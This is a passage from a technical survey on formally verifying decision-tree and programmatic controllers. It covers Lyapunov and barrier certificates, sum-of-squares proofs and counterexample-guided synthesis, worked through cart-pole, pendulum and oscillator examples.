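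A tree with linear leaves could represent any of these grid policies exactly. They are easy to verify because they have few boxes and a simple rule in each, and a policy can have both without being trained as a tree. The cart-pole trees of König and colleagues are ordinary decision trees, but none of them has a proof for 200 steps.

### Why proofs on the same benchmark differ

Three groups have verified cart-pole trees from start states that include the box $[-0.05, 0.05]^4$, with very different results:

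| | Tree | Property | Proven for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | one test | pole's angle within a limit, linear model | 10 steps |
| Schilling and colleagues | two tests | pole within 0.06 radians | unlimited time |
| König and colleagues | up to seven tests deep | pole within 0.2094 radians and cart within 2.4 of the centre | at least 92.7 steps on average after training |

König and colleagues describe their proofs as about nine times as long as those in earlier work on this benchmark, but they compare them only with the ten-step proofs of Bastani and colleagues and of Vasic and colleagues. The proof for unlimited time concerns a much smaller tree and ignores the cart, so it has to follow only two state variables. Proving a limit on the cart's position requires all four. Larger trees also have more thresholds for a set to cross.

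The start set can affect the number of pieces as much as the tree does. In the cart-pole test of Tian and colleagues, only the pole's angle varies at the start, between 0.02 and 0.021 radians, and the other three state variables are fixed at 0.02. A set this narrow rarely straddles a threshold, so the analysis splits it into few pieces.

For the mountain car, Schilling and colleagues start from positions between $-0.505$ and $-0.445$, which is 30 per cent of the standard range. König and colleagues cover the whole range, from $-0.6$ to $-0.4$, by dividing it into 16,384 equal parts and verifying each one separately. This is feasible because the car always starts at rest, so only its position varies. Dividing each of the four state variables in the cart-pole start box into as many parts would produce about $7 \times 10^{16}$ boxes.

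## Stability proofs for tree controllers

A tree can keep a system within bounds forever without bringing it to rest. Schilling and colleagues' two-test cart-pole tree provably holds the pole within 0.06 radians of upright, but it always pushes with $-1$ or $+1$, so the cart and pole never stand still. Stability requires the state to converge to the target, and proving convergence requires different tools from proving that the state stays within bounds.

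### A safe tree that never settles

The running example has the same weakness. Its start interval $[-1, 1]$ is an inductive invariant, but the tree's action at 0 is $0.5$, so the system leaves the target as soon as it gets there. After the first step, the state is never more than 0.5 from 0, and its distance from 0 follows the rule

$$|x'| = 0.5 - 0.9\,|x|.$$

The distance stays the same from one step to the next when $|x| = 0.5/1.9 = 5/19$, or about 0.263. Any deviation from this value shrinks by 10 per cent per step, so every trajectory converges to a cycle that alternates between $5/19$ and $-5/19$.

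A third leaf with the action 0 lets the system rest at the target:

$$x' = \begin{cases} 0.9x + 0.5 & \text{if } x \le -0.1,\\ 0.9x & \text{if } -0.1 < x \le 0.1,\\ 0.9x - 0.5 & \text{if } x > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

Let $V(x) = x^2$. In the middle leaf, $V(x') = 0.81x^2$, so $V$ falls by 19 per cent per step. A state with $|x| < 0.1$ moves closer to 0 at each step, so it stays in the leaf and converges to 0. This proves that the system is stable at 0.

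The cycle survives, however, because $\pm 5/19$ lie outside the new leaf. All of $[-1, 1]$ is still safe, but only some of it converges. From 0.5, the next state is $-0.05$, which is in the middle leaf. From 0.2, the next state is $-0.32$, and the system then approaches the cycle. Within $[-1, 1]$, the region of attraction consists of three separate pieces,

$$\left(-\tfrac23, -\tfrac49\right], \quad (-0.1, 0.1], \quad \left(\tfrac49, \tfrac23\right],$$

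which make up about 32 per cent of the interval. The argument with $V = x^2$ finds only the middle piece.

### Lyapunov functions and sums of squares

The function $V$ in this example is a Lyapunov function. For a system in continuous time with dynamics $\dot{s} = f(s)$, the conditions are

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0, \qquad \dot{V}(s) = \nabla V(s) \cdot f(s) < 0,$$

where the two inequalities must hold for every $s \ne 0$ in the region considered. In discrete time, the last condition becomes $V(f(s)) < V(s)$. For a pendulum with friction, the mechanical energy almost satisfies these conditions. It stops falling only for the instant when the pendulum turns round, and an extension of the theory covers such cases.

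The conditions alone do not show which start states converge, because a trajectory might leave the region where $V$ falls. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, therefore uses a level set, $\{s : V(s) \le \rho\}$. If this set is bounded and $V$ falls everywhere in it except at 0, the whole set lies inside the region of attraction, because a trajectory could leave only if $V$ rose above $\rho$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, but most trees are discontinuous at their thresholds.

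If the dynamics are linear, $\dot{s} = As$, a stable system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(s) = s^T P s$, and standard algorithms find the matrix $P$. For nonlinear dynamics, even checking a given $V$ is hard, since the inequalities must hold at infinitely many states. Sum-of-squares optimisation makes this manageable when $V$ and $f$ are polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative. For example,

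$$x^4 - 2x^2y + 2y^2 = (x^2 - y)^2 + y^2.$$

A computer can search for such a decomposition by writing the polynomial as $m^T Q m$, where $m$ is a list of products of variables (here $x^2$ and $y$) and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$. The search is then a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle efficiently.

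The decrease usually holds only inside a level set, so the program needs a way to ignore the states outside it. It adds a multiplier $\lambda(s)$, itself a sum of squares, and requires that

$$-\dot{V} + \lambda\,(V - \rho) \ \text{ is a sum of squares.}$$

Inside the level set, $V - \rho$ is negative or zero, so the second term can only lower the total. If the total is still non-negative, $-\dot V$ must be too. Tedrake's example is $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$ with $V = x^2$, which converges to 0 from every start between $-1$ and $1$. Here $-\dot{V} = 2x^2 - 2x^4$. With $\rho = 0.81$ and $\lambda = 2x^2$,

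$$2x^2 - 2x^4 + 2x^2(x^2 - 0.81) = 0.38x^2.$$

The right-hand side is a square that is positive except at 0. This line proves convergence from every starting point with $|x| \le 0.9$. A reader can check it without knowing how the solver found $\lambda$.

A failed sum-of-squares search does not show that a system is unstable. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid Lyapunov function, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the known example $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$.

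### The cart-pole proof

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability for a cart-pole tree distilled from a neural network. The tree earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so the network wasn't trained to bring the system to rest. It also couldn't have kept the system at rest, because its only actions were pushes of $-1$ and $+1$.

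They then replaced the network with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which calculates actions from a model of the dynamics. It repeatedly approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic, and solves the simplified problem. Near the target, where all four state variables were within 0.05 of zero, they used the exact solution for the linearised system. VIPER distilled this controller into a tree with one test and two leaves, each holding a linear function of the state. The tree also earned a reward of 200.

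The proof considers only the leaf that contains the target. Its linear function $\beta^T s$ turns the closed loop into a single smooth system, and a degree-5 Taylor polynomial replaces the sines and cosines in the cart-pole equations. Bastani and colleagues took $V = s^T P s$ from the linearised system and looked for the largest $\rho$ such that, for some non-negative $\lambda(s)$,

$$\lambda(s)\,\big(s^T P f(s)\big) + \big(\rho - s^T P s\big)\,\|s\|^2 \le 0 \quad \text{for all } s.$$

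Strictly inside the level set, the second term is positive (except at 0), so the first must be negative and $V$ falls. (The paper's explanation swaps the cases inside and outside the level set, but the formula is correct.) This version never multiplies $\rho$ by $\lambda$, so one optimisation finds both, whereas Tedrake's basic condition above requires trying values of $\rho$ in turn.

The solver took 3.9 seconds and returned $\rho = 3.75$. The level set contains every state with all four entries between $-0.03$ and $0.03$. That box has about 13 per cent of the volume of the usual cart-pole start box, $[-0.05, 0.05]^4$. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that enumerates small pieces of the state space, the only kind they knew of that could handle neural networks. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with $10^{-15}$ times the volume of the level set. If the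 two regions had the same shape, the smaller one would be about 5,600 times narrower in each direction.

The proof holds for the Taylor polynomial, not the original equations. The difference could change the size of the region but not the basic result, because stability near the target depends only on the linear terms, which the polynomial reproduces exactly. A more important limit is that the proof covers only one linear formula in the tree, and that formula imitates a controller already known to be stable near the target.

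### Trajectories that leave the leaf

The linear formula controls the system only while the state is in its leaf. Bastani and colleagues account for this by intersecting two sets. If $\tilde{U}$ is the region of attraction under the linear controller alone and $R_0$ is the set of states that reach the leaf, they give the tree's region of attraction as

$$U = \tilde{U} \cap R_0.$$

This step is not valid in general, because a trajectory can start in $U$, leave the leaf's region and come under a different rule before it converges.

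In a modified version of the running example, the middle leaf covers $(-0.1, 0.5]$ and applies the linear function $a = -1.8x$, while the outer leaves keep the actions $0.5$ and $-0.5$. In the middle leaf, $x' = 0.9x - 1.8x = -0.9x$. Under this linear controller alone, the state converges to $0$ from every start, so the formula for $U$ gives the whole leaf. But from $0.4$ the next state is $-0.36$, which is in the left leaf, where the action is $0.5$. The run continues with $0.176$, $-0.158$ and $0.357$, and approaches a cycle between about $0.276$ and $-0.249$ instead of converging to $0$.

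Although a state can't jump over a threshold in continuous time, it can still move across one. For example, a pole just inside an angle threshold may be swinging towards it, and the linear controller may have to let the pole cross the threshold before bringing it back.

The sound version uses a level set that lies inside the leaf. Since $V$ falls throughout this set, the state never leaves it and so stays in the leaf. In the modified example, $V = x^2$ and the nearest threshold is $-0.1$, so the proof covers $|x| < 0.1$.

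For $V = s^T P s$, this requirement is easy to check. Within the level set, the largest value of entry $s_i$ is $\sqrt{\rho\,(P^{-1})_{ii}}$, where $(P^{-1})_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the inverse of $P$. The level set fits inside the leaf if

$$\rho < \frac{c^2}{(P^{-1})_{ii}}$$

for every threshold $c$ on an entry $i$ that bounds the leaf. The cart-pole tree has only one test, so a single comparison would decide whether $\rho = 3.75$ is small enough. The paper reports neither the threshold nor $P$. If 3.75 is too large, a smaller $\rho$ gives a valid proof for a smaller region, as long as the threshold does not pass through the target itself. Bastani and colleagues suggest training the tree to place its tests far from the target, which would help here too.

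Discrete-time proofs for neural controllers need the same care. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses the part of a level set of $V$ that lies inside a box, because the verifier accepts only boxes as input. If $V$ decreases, the next state stays in the level set, but the proof must also show that it doesn't jump out of the box.

### One formula per leaf

A level set inside one leaf can be very small, and if the target lies on a threshold, no level set around it fits inside one leaf. Larger regions require a Lyapunov function that works across several leaves, and sometimes a single formula is enough. If the zero-action leaf of the running example covers $(-0.3, 0.3]$ instead of $(-0.1, 0.1]$, the points $\pm 5/19$ lie inside it and the cycle disappears. $V = x^2$ then decreases at every step from every non-zero state in $[-1, 1]$, so every state in the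 interval converges to zero.

Often no single quadratic formula works. Johansson and Rantzer (1996), in *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, give an example with two regions:

$$\begin{aligned} x_1 < 0:&\quad \dot{x}_1 = -5x_1 - 4x_2, \quad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - 2x_2,\\ x_1 \ge 0:&\quad \dot{x}_1 = -2x_1 - 4x_2, \quad \dot{x}_2 = 20x_1 - 2x_2. \end{aligned}$$

Simulated trajectories spiral into the origin, but Johansson and Rantzer show that no quadratic function $s^T P s$ falls in both regions. They use a function with a separate formula for each region. One that works is

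$$V = \begin{cases} x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 < 0,\\ 15x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

On the left, $\dot{V} = -7(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 3x_1^2 - 5x_2^2$. On the right, the cross terms cancel and $\dot{V} = -60x_1^2 - 12x_2^2$. Both derivatives are negative except at the origin. At the boundary, where $x_1 = 0$, both formulas for $V$ equal $3x_2^2$, so $V$ doesn't jump when the state crosses.

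The general method assigns an unknown matrix to each region and lets neighbouring formulas differ only by terms that vanish on their shared boundary. Each formula needs to decrease only inside its own region. A multiplier restricts the condition to that region, as in sum-of-squares proofs. All the conditions form one semidefinite program. The regions need not touch the origin, and the rules may contain constant terms. In one of Johansson and Rantzer's examples, the cuts are at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, as in a tree with two tests and three linear leaves.

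For a controller that reads the state once per period, the discrete-time version is a better fit. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) describes its main requirement: the function must fall on every possible transition from one region to another. If leaf $i$ has the rule $s' = A_i s + b_i$, the condition is

$$V_j(A_i s + b_i) < V_i(s)$$

for every non-zero state $s$ in leaf $i$ whose next state is in leaf $j$. The formulas no longer have to agree at the thresholds. A tree with 16 leaves has at most 256 such pairs, and many of them are usually impossible. The number of conditions therefore does not depend on a horizon, but a suitable set of quadratic formulas may not exist even if the system is stable.

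### When the state slides along a threshold

In continuous time, the rules on both sides of a threshold may push the state towards it. For example, if $\dot{x} = 0.5$ for $x \le 0$ and $\dot{x} = -0.5$ for $x > 0$, an ideal controller brings the state to 0 and holds it there by switching infinitely fast. With several state variables, the state can travel along the threshold during this switching, which *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) calls a "sliding motion". The state's velocity is then a weighted average of the velocities on the two sides.

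A controller with a control period of 0.02 can't switch infinitely fast. In the one-variable example, the state overshoots 0 by up to 0.01 and keeps oscillating around it. A stability proof for the ideal continuous system therefore does not cover a tree that holds each action for a full period.

Sliding also creates a problem for piecewise functions. Johansson and Rantzer remark that their continuous functions fall along sliding motions too, but there are counterexamples. Consider

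$$\dot{x}_1 = -10x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2,$$

with a tree that chooses $u = -2|x_2|$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $u = 2|x_2|$ otherwise. (Testing the sign of $x_2$ as well makes all four leaves linear.) No controller can stabilise this system, because $x_2$ grows whatever $u$ is. Yet the function $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 1.8\,|x_1||x_2|$ is continuous, positive and quadratic in each leaf, and in every leaf

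$$\dot{V} = -20x_1^2 - 20.2\,|x_1||x_2| - 1.6x_2^2.$$

For any fixed $x_2$, $V$ is smallest at the threshold $x_1 = 0$. In every leaf, the state moves toward the threshold, which lowers $V$ faster than the growth of $x_2$ raises it. Once the state reaches the threshold, it slides along it, and $V = x_2^2$ grows without bound.

Johansson and Rantzer's theorem is still correct, since it covers only trajectories that follow one region's dynamics at a time. Their two-region example has no such valley, because the slopes of its two formulas match at the boundary. For a tree whose thresholds can attract the state from both sides, a proof must also check that $V$ decreases along the averaged motion. *Data-driven stabilization of switched and constrained linear systems* (2022) notes that delays and discretised controllers prevent ideal sliding in practice, but that ideal sliding closely approximates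 how a system behaves under fast switching.

### Recent methods and their reach

Trees can also imitate controllers that already have a stability proof. Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, do this for model predictive control of linear systems. Its control law is continuous and piecewise linear with finitely many regions, so an oblique tree with linear leaves can represent it exactly. A tree trained on examples may still contain errors, and they bound the difference between the two controllers at any state by

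$$\delta + J + (K_{\text{tree}} + K_{\text{MPC}})\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\,h}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error on the training states, $J$ is the largest jump between neighbouring leaves, the two $K$s measure how steeply the controllers change, $n$ is the number of state variables and $h$ is the spacing of the training grid. For example, with two variables, $h = 0.01$, both $K$s equal to 5, $\delta = 0.001$ and $J = 0.02$, the bound is about 0.092, of which the grid spacing accounts for 0.071. The formula includes only one jump between a state and the nearest training state, so the bound can be too low if several thresholds lie between them.

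Ren and colleagues then prove input-to-state stability, which means that the state approaches the target and stays within a distance of it that depends on the tree's error. If the tree is imperfect, the state may never reach the target. The theorem holds only if the error is below some positive limit, but it does not give a value for that limit. It also assumes that the original controller is stable.

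Most other recent work concerns neural networks. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) alternates between a learner that proposes a Lyapunov function and a verifier that accepts it or returns a state where it fails. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses guaranteed bounds on violations of the Lyapunov conditions during training, so that the controller is easier to verify. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the policy's value function, its expected long-term cost. Value functions usually do not satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, so the method adds a trained correction and relaxes the conditions. It certified policies on standard control benchmarks, which enumeration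 could barely begin to do in 2018.

Hyperlyve makes the Lyapunov function itself a ReLU network, which is linear within each of finitely many regions. This simplifies both checks. If $V$ is positive at every corner of a region other than the origin, it is positive throughout the region except at the origin. Its slope $g$ is constant within each region, so the decrease condition reduces to $g \cdot f(s) < 0$, which branch and bound can verify for the exact nonlinear dynamics. In one example, a network with eight units divides a square into 16 regions, and the verifier finds violations in ten of them, which it returns for further training. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying such functions is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Their tool nevertheless lists the regions over 150 times faster than competing tools.

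Hyperlyve requires a continuously differentiable closed loop, which rules out a tree whose action jumps at its thresholds. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) covers piecewise-linear closed loops that a ReLU network can represent, which are always continuous. Either method could still verify the part of a tree controller around the target, where a single linear leaf is active, if the proof also shows that trajectories stay inside that leaf.

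## Synthesising a program together with its safety certificate

A proof attempt can fail because the policy is unsafe or because the proof method is too weak. After such a failure, Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand, while VESPA retrains the tree and attempts the proof again. Synthesis methods search for the policy and its proof together, and keep only policies that they can verify. The method of Zhu and colleagues, the main example here, imitates a neural network with a short program and proves the program safe for unlimited time.

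### Guess, check, guess again

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) writes the task as a formula,

$$\exists\, \theta_u, \theta_c\ \ \forall x \in X:\ \phi,$$

where $\theta_u$ are the numbers in the policy, $\theta_c$ are the numbers in the certificate, and $\phi$ stands for the conditions that make the certificate a proof. The difficulty is that $\phi$ must hold at infinitely many states.

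Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) credits to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a candidate that only has to satisfy the conditions on a finite list of states, and the verifier checks it on all states. If the verifier finds a state where the conditions fail, it adds that state to the list and the learner tries again. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) used such a loop to synthesise digital controllers.

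For example, a learner might look for a $k$ such that the rule $a = -kx$ keeps every state in $[-1, 1]$ inside that interval under the dynamics $x' = 0.9x + a$. If it first tries $k = 2.5$, the verifier can return the counterexample $x = 1$, where the next state is $-1.6$. To work at $x = 1$, the next $k$ must be between $-0.1$ and $1.9$. Every such $k$ also works on the rest of the interval, so this one counterexample rules out every unsafe $k$ and the second try passes.

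### Imitating the network

Zhu and colleagues start from a network trained by reinforcement learning. Among all programs of a given form that are provably safe, they want the one that acts most like the network. The user supplies the form as a sketch, in their experiments a linear function with unknown coefficients:

$$P_\theta(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n + \theta_{n+1}.$$

The search begins with all coefficients at zero. It runs the program in the simulated environment and adds up a score over the states $s_t$ of each run:

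$$d_t = \begin{cases} -\,(P_\theta(s_t) - \pi(s_t))^2 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe},\\ -\text{MAX} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe}, \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the original network and MAX is a large penalty. Since the program chooses the actions, the score compares it with the network in states that the program itself visits, as the relabelling step in distillation does.

To improve the score, the search picks a random direction $\delta$, tries the coefficients $\theta + \nu\delta$ and $\theta - \nu\delta$ for a small $\nu$, and moves towards the better of the two:

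$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{d(\theta + \nu\delta) - d(\theta - \nu\delta)}{\nu}\, \delta.$$

Here $d(\theta)$ is the total score and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The penalty steers the search away from unsafe programs, but a finite number of runs cannot prove that a program is safe, so the result is only a candidate.

The network is a useful guide even though its own safety is unproven. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear rule directly on a pendulum task that limited the action to between $-1$ and $1$. Both reinforcement learning and random search failed, but imitating a network quickly produced a linear rule that met the limit.

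Their main example is a pendulum that has to balance upright. Its state consists of the angle $\eta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$. Both start between $-20°$ and $20°$ (per second, for $\omega$), and a state is unsafe if either one is outside $\pm 90°$. The search found the rule

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega.$$

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the pendulum upright, and the second like a damper. After converting angles to radians, the program gives an action of $-2.1$ for a pendulum at rest at $10°$, and $-3.1$ for one at the same angle falling outwards at $10°$ per second.

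### Barrier certificates

To prove the rule safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, a function $E$ of the state that satisfies three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} E(s) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } s,\\ E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every start state } s,\\ E(s') - E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every step from } s \text{ to } s'. \end{aligned}$$

Every run starts with $E \le 0$, and $E$ never rises, so no run can reach an unsafe state, where $E$ is positive. The set of states with $E \le 0$ is therefore an inductive invariant, which proves safety for unlimited time.

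The third condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if every state with $E \le 0$ led to another state with $E \le 0$. In the two-leaf example, $E = x^2 - 1$ meets this weaker requirement because states in $[-1, 1]$ stay there. But it violates the third condition, since $E$ rises from $-1$ to $-0.75$ when the state moves from $x = 0$ to $0.5$. Any quadratic that satisfies the first two conditions is a positive multiple of $x^2 - 1$, so no quadratic satisfies all three, even though the system is safe.

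In return, the strict condition makes the search easier. If two functions satisfy all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them, so the valid certificates form a convex set. The user chooses a maximum degree for $E$, and a sum-of-squares solver looks for the coefficients. The pendulum has two variables, so a polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients. The solver found a certificate for the rule above, and the states with $E \le 0$ lie well inside the $\pm 90°$ limits.

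In continuous time, the third condition only has to hold on the boundary. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2025) requires $\nabla E \cdot f < 0$ wherever $E = 0$. A continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary to escape, and it cannot do so if $E$ is decreasing there. In discrete time, the system can jump over the boundary in one step, so the condition must also cover the states inside.

### How the program gets its branches

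Zhu and colleagues then tightened the pendulum's limit to $23°$. They could no longer find a single linear rule that they could prove safe from every starting state, so the program needed several rules and a way to choose between them.

An ordinary CEGIS loop doesn't fit here, because a sum-of-squares solver that finds no certificate does not return a failing state. Zhu and colleagues therefore count any start state without a proof as a counterexample. Their loop works as follows:

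1. Pick a start state that no certificate covers yet.
2. Search for a rule and a certificate for the whole start set.
3. If there is no certificate, halve the size of the region around the chosen state and search again for the starts inside it.
4. If there is one, save the rule as a new branch, with its invariant as the condition for using it. Return to the first step until Z3 confirms that the invariants together cover every start state.

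One example is a Duffing oscillator with dynamics $\dot{x} = y$ and $\dot{y} = -0.6y - x - x^3 + a$, where $a$ is the control action. Initial states satisfy $|x| \le 2.5$ and $|y| \le 2$, and a state is unsafe if $x$ or $y$ is outside $[-5, 5]$. From the initial state $(-0.46, -0.36)$, the loop found the rule $a = 0.39x - 1.41y$ and an invariant that proves it safe for some of the initial states. This invariant did not cover $(2.249, 2)$, so the loop used that state to find a second rule, $a = 0.88x - 2.34y$, with its own invariant. Together, the two invariants cover every initial state.

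For the $23°$ pendulum, the loop produced three branches:

| Branch | Action |
|---|---|
| first | $-17.28\eta - 10.09\omega$ |
| second | $-17.34\eta - 10.74\omega$ |
| third | $-25.79\eta - 16.25\omega$ |

The program evaluates the three certificates in order and uses the first branch whose polynomial is zero or negative. If the pendulum starts at rest at $-20°$, the first polynomial is about $-107$, so the first rule applies. At $+20°$, the first two polynomials are about 472 and 39 and the third is about $-97$, so the third rule applies and gives a push of $-9.0$. The second branch covers starts such as $-20°$ with a velocity of $20°$ per second back towards upright. If all three polynomials are positive, the program stops with an error, but it never reaches such a state from a permitted start.

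Switching between branches cannot invalidate the proof, because the state stays inside a branch's invariant while that branch is in control, and the program changes branch only when the state also enters the region of an earlier one. A program with $k$ branches therefore switches at most $k - 1$ times. The rules are easy to read except for their conditions. The first test is a polynomial with 13 terms, whereas a test in a decision tree compares one variable with a threshold.

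### Fifteen control tasks

The method found a verified program for all 15 tasks that Zhu and colleagues tried, with 2 to 18 state variables. A selection:

| Task | Variables | Branches | Synthesis time | Network failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 s | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 3 | 1 | 168 s | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s | 182 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 |
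| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 8 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 |

The failures are those of the original network, which violated the safety property in eight of the 15 tasks. Eleven programs needed only one branch. The pendulum has only two variables but took almost as long as the eight-car platoon, because its tight limit made the loop search for several rules.

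The cart-pole program keeps the pole within 30° of upright and the cart within 0.3 metres of the centre, for unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues' proof for a cart-pole tree also covers unlimited time but leaves out the cart. However, their tree can only push with full force to one side or the other, while a linear rule can reduce its force as the pole nears upright. The two proofs also use different models of the dynamics.

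The programs are safe but slow. On cart-pole, the program took 1,913 steps on average to bring the system to rest, while the network with the program as its fallback took 681. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose using the programs as fallbacks for the networks rather than as replacements.

### Why a search can fail

As with Lyapunov functions, a failed search does not show that the program is unsafe. The chosen form of certificate may be too simple, like the quadratics in the running example. Zhu and colleagues measured how the maximum degree of the polynomial affects verification time:

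| Task | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none in 2 hours | 22.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | none in 2 hours | 24 s | 25.1 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 172.9 s | 540.2 s | none in 2 hours |

A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. For the two-variable pendulum, this gives 6, 15 and 45 coefficients at degrees 2, 4 and 8. For the 16-variable platoon, it gives 153, 4,845 and 735,471, which explains why degree 8 was infeasible. The user has to choose a degree high enough for a certificate to exist and low enough for the solver to find it.

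The loop can also run forever, repeatedly halving the region around a start state without finding a proof. This can happen because the sketch is too simple or because the network itself is unsafe from that state. The loop cannot distinguish these cases.

Sum-of-squares solvers accept only polynomials, so Zhu and colleagues replace sines and similar terms with Taylor polynomials, as Bastani and colleagues did for cart-pole. They also approximate the continuous motion by Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step (0.01 seconds in the experiments) and adds the result to the state. They acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. The method allows for bounded disturbances, such as the unknown curvature of a road, by requiring the third condition to hold for every disturbance within the bounds. If the bounds are wide enough to include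 the approximation errors, the proof covers them too.

Another way to obtain polynomials is to add variables. For instance, two variables can replace an angle $\theta$, one for its sine and one for its cosine. Their rates of change, $\dot\theta\cos\theta$ and $-\dot\theta\sin\theta$, are polynomials in the new variables and the angular velocity. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) applies such a reformulation to two robot models. This adds one variable to each model and increases the number of terms in a degree-4 certificate from 126 to 210 for one robot and from 210 to 330 for the other.

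Rounding is a further concern because the solver works with floating-point numbers, so the squares it returns add up only approximately to the required polynomial. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, Z3 checks that the invariants cover the start states, but the invariants come from a numerical solver, Mosek. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked certificates from SynNLF, a tool that verifies Lyapunov functions with sums of squares. SynNLF had reported success on seven of eight systems, but four of the seven certificates failed the recheck. The recheck also removed any relaxations in the original conditions, so rounding may not explain all four failures.

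### Lyapunov functions as certificates

The same loop can search for a Lyapunov function $V$ instead of a barrier certificate $E$. $V$ has to decrease at every step until the state reaches the target, whereas $E$ only has to be non-increasing.

A Lyapunov function also restricts the program, because the system must be able to rest at the target. For a pendulum with its target at zero, the linear sketch therefore cannot have a constant term. The certificate no longer refers to start or unsafe states, so proving safety as well as convergence requires a level set of $V$ that contains every start state and no unsafe state.

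Branches are easier to combine here than in an ordinary tree. If each branch's region is a level set of that branch's Lyapunov function, the program switches only finitely many times. The last branch then brings the state to the target, and the functions don't have to match where their regions meet. Zhu and colleagues mention an extension to stability in a footnote and leave the details to a supplement.

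For neural controllers, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* lists several methods that train the policy and a Lyapunov function together. One uses gradients to help find states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, and verifies the result with α,β-CROWN after training. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that such methods become hard to scale as the certificate, the policy or the number of state variables grows.

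### Training on the verifier's own errors

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, changed both the starting point and the kind of proof. Their tool, VEL, gets its first program from the method of Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, which learns a program's structure and numerical parameters directly instead of imitating a network. The proof uses set propagation with Taylor models.

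One task is to steer an oscillator past a small obstacle and, within 120 steps, into a target square where both variables are between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. The first program succeeded in extensive simulations, but the proof failed because the computed sets kept growing. The simulated runs could not help repair the program because none had failed.

VEL measures how far the computed sets violate the property. If the last set reaches up to $x_1 = 0.08$, for example, it exceeds the target by 0.03. The loss is the largest violation over the whole run, and a loss of zero proves that the property holds. VEL reduces the loss with the same kind of random search that Zhu and colleagues used, but it evaluates each candidate with a full reachability analysis instead of a batch of simulations. The search can therefore favour programs that are easier to verify as well as safer ones. VESPA, by contrast, trains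 on ordinary runs.

VEL verified programs for all 14 tasks. Seven passed on the first attempt. The others each took between 2 and 196 seconds in total, and the oscillator took 26. Wang and Zhu also ran two network verifiers, ReachNN* and Verisig, on separately trained networks for the same tasks. Verisig took 1,512 seconds on a cruise-control network, while VEL checked its final program for that task in 5.6 seconds. The mountain car was an exception, since its program took 233 seconds to check and the network took 52.

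These proofs cover a fixed number of steps, but for three tasks Wang and Zhu extended them to unlimited time by showing, as in toy Pong, that every run safely returns to the region where it started.

The verified program also differs slightly from the one a reader sees. To make the program differentiable, VEL replaces each if-then-else with a weighted average of its two branches, where the weights depend on how clearly the state passes or fails the test. At the oscillator's start, the "then" branch has a weight of about 0.0004, so the average is almost the same as a hard choice. Near the threshold, the two branches have similar weights. The proof covers the averaged version, and a program that switches abruptly would need its own proof. VEL may also stop improving before the loss reaches zero, leaving neither a proof nor a genuine counterexample.

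### Language models as the learner

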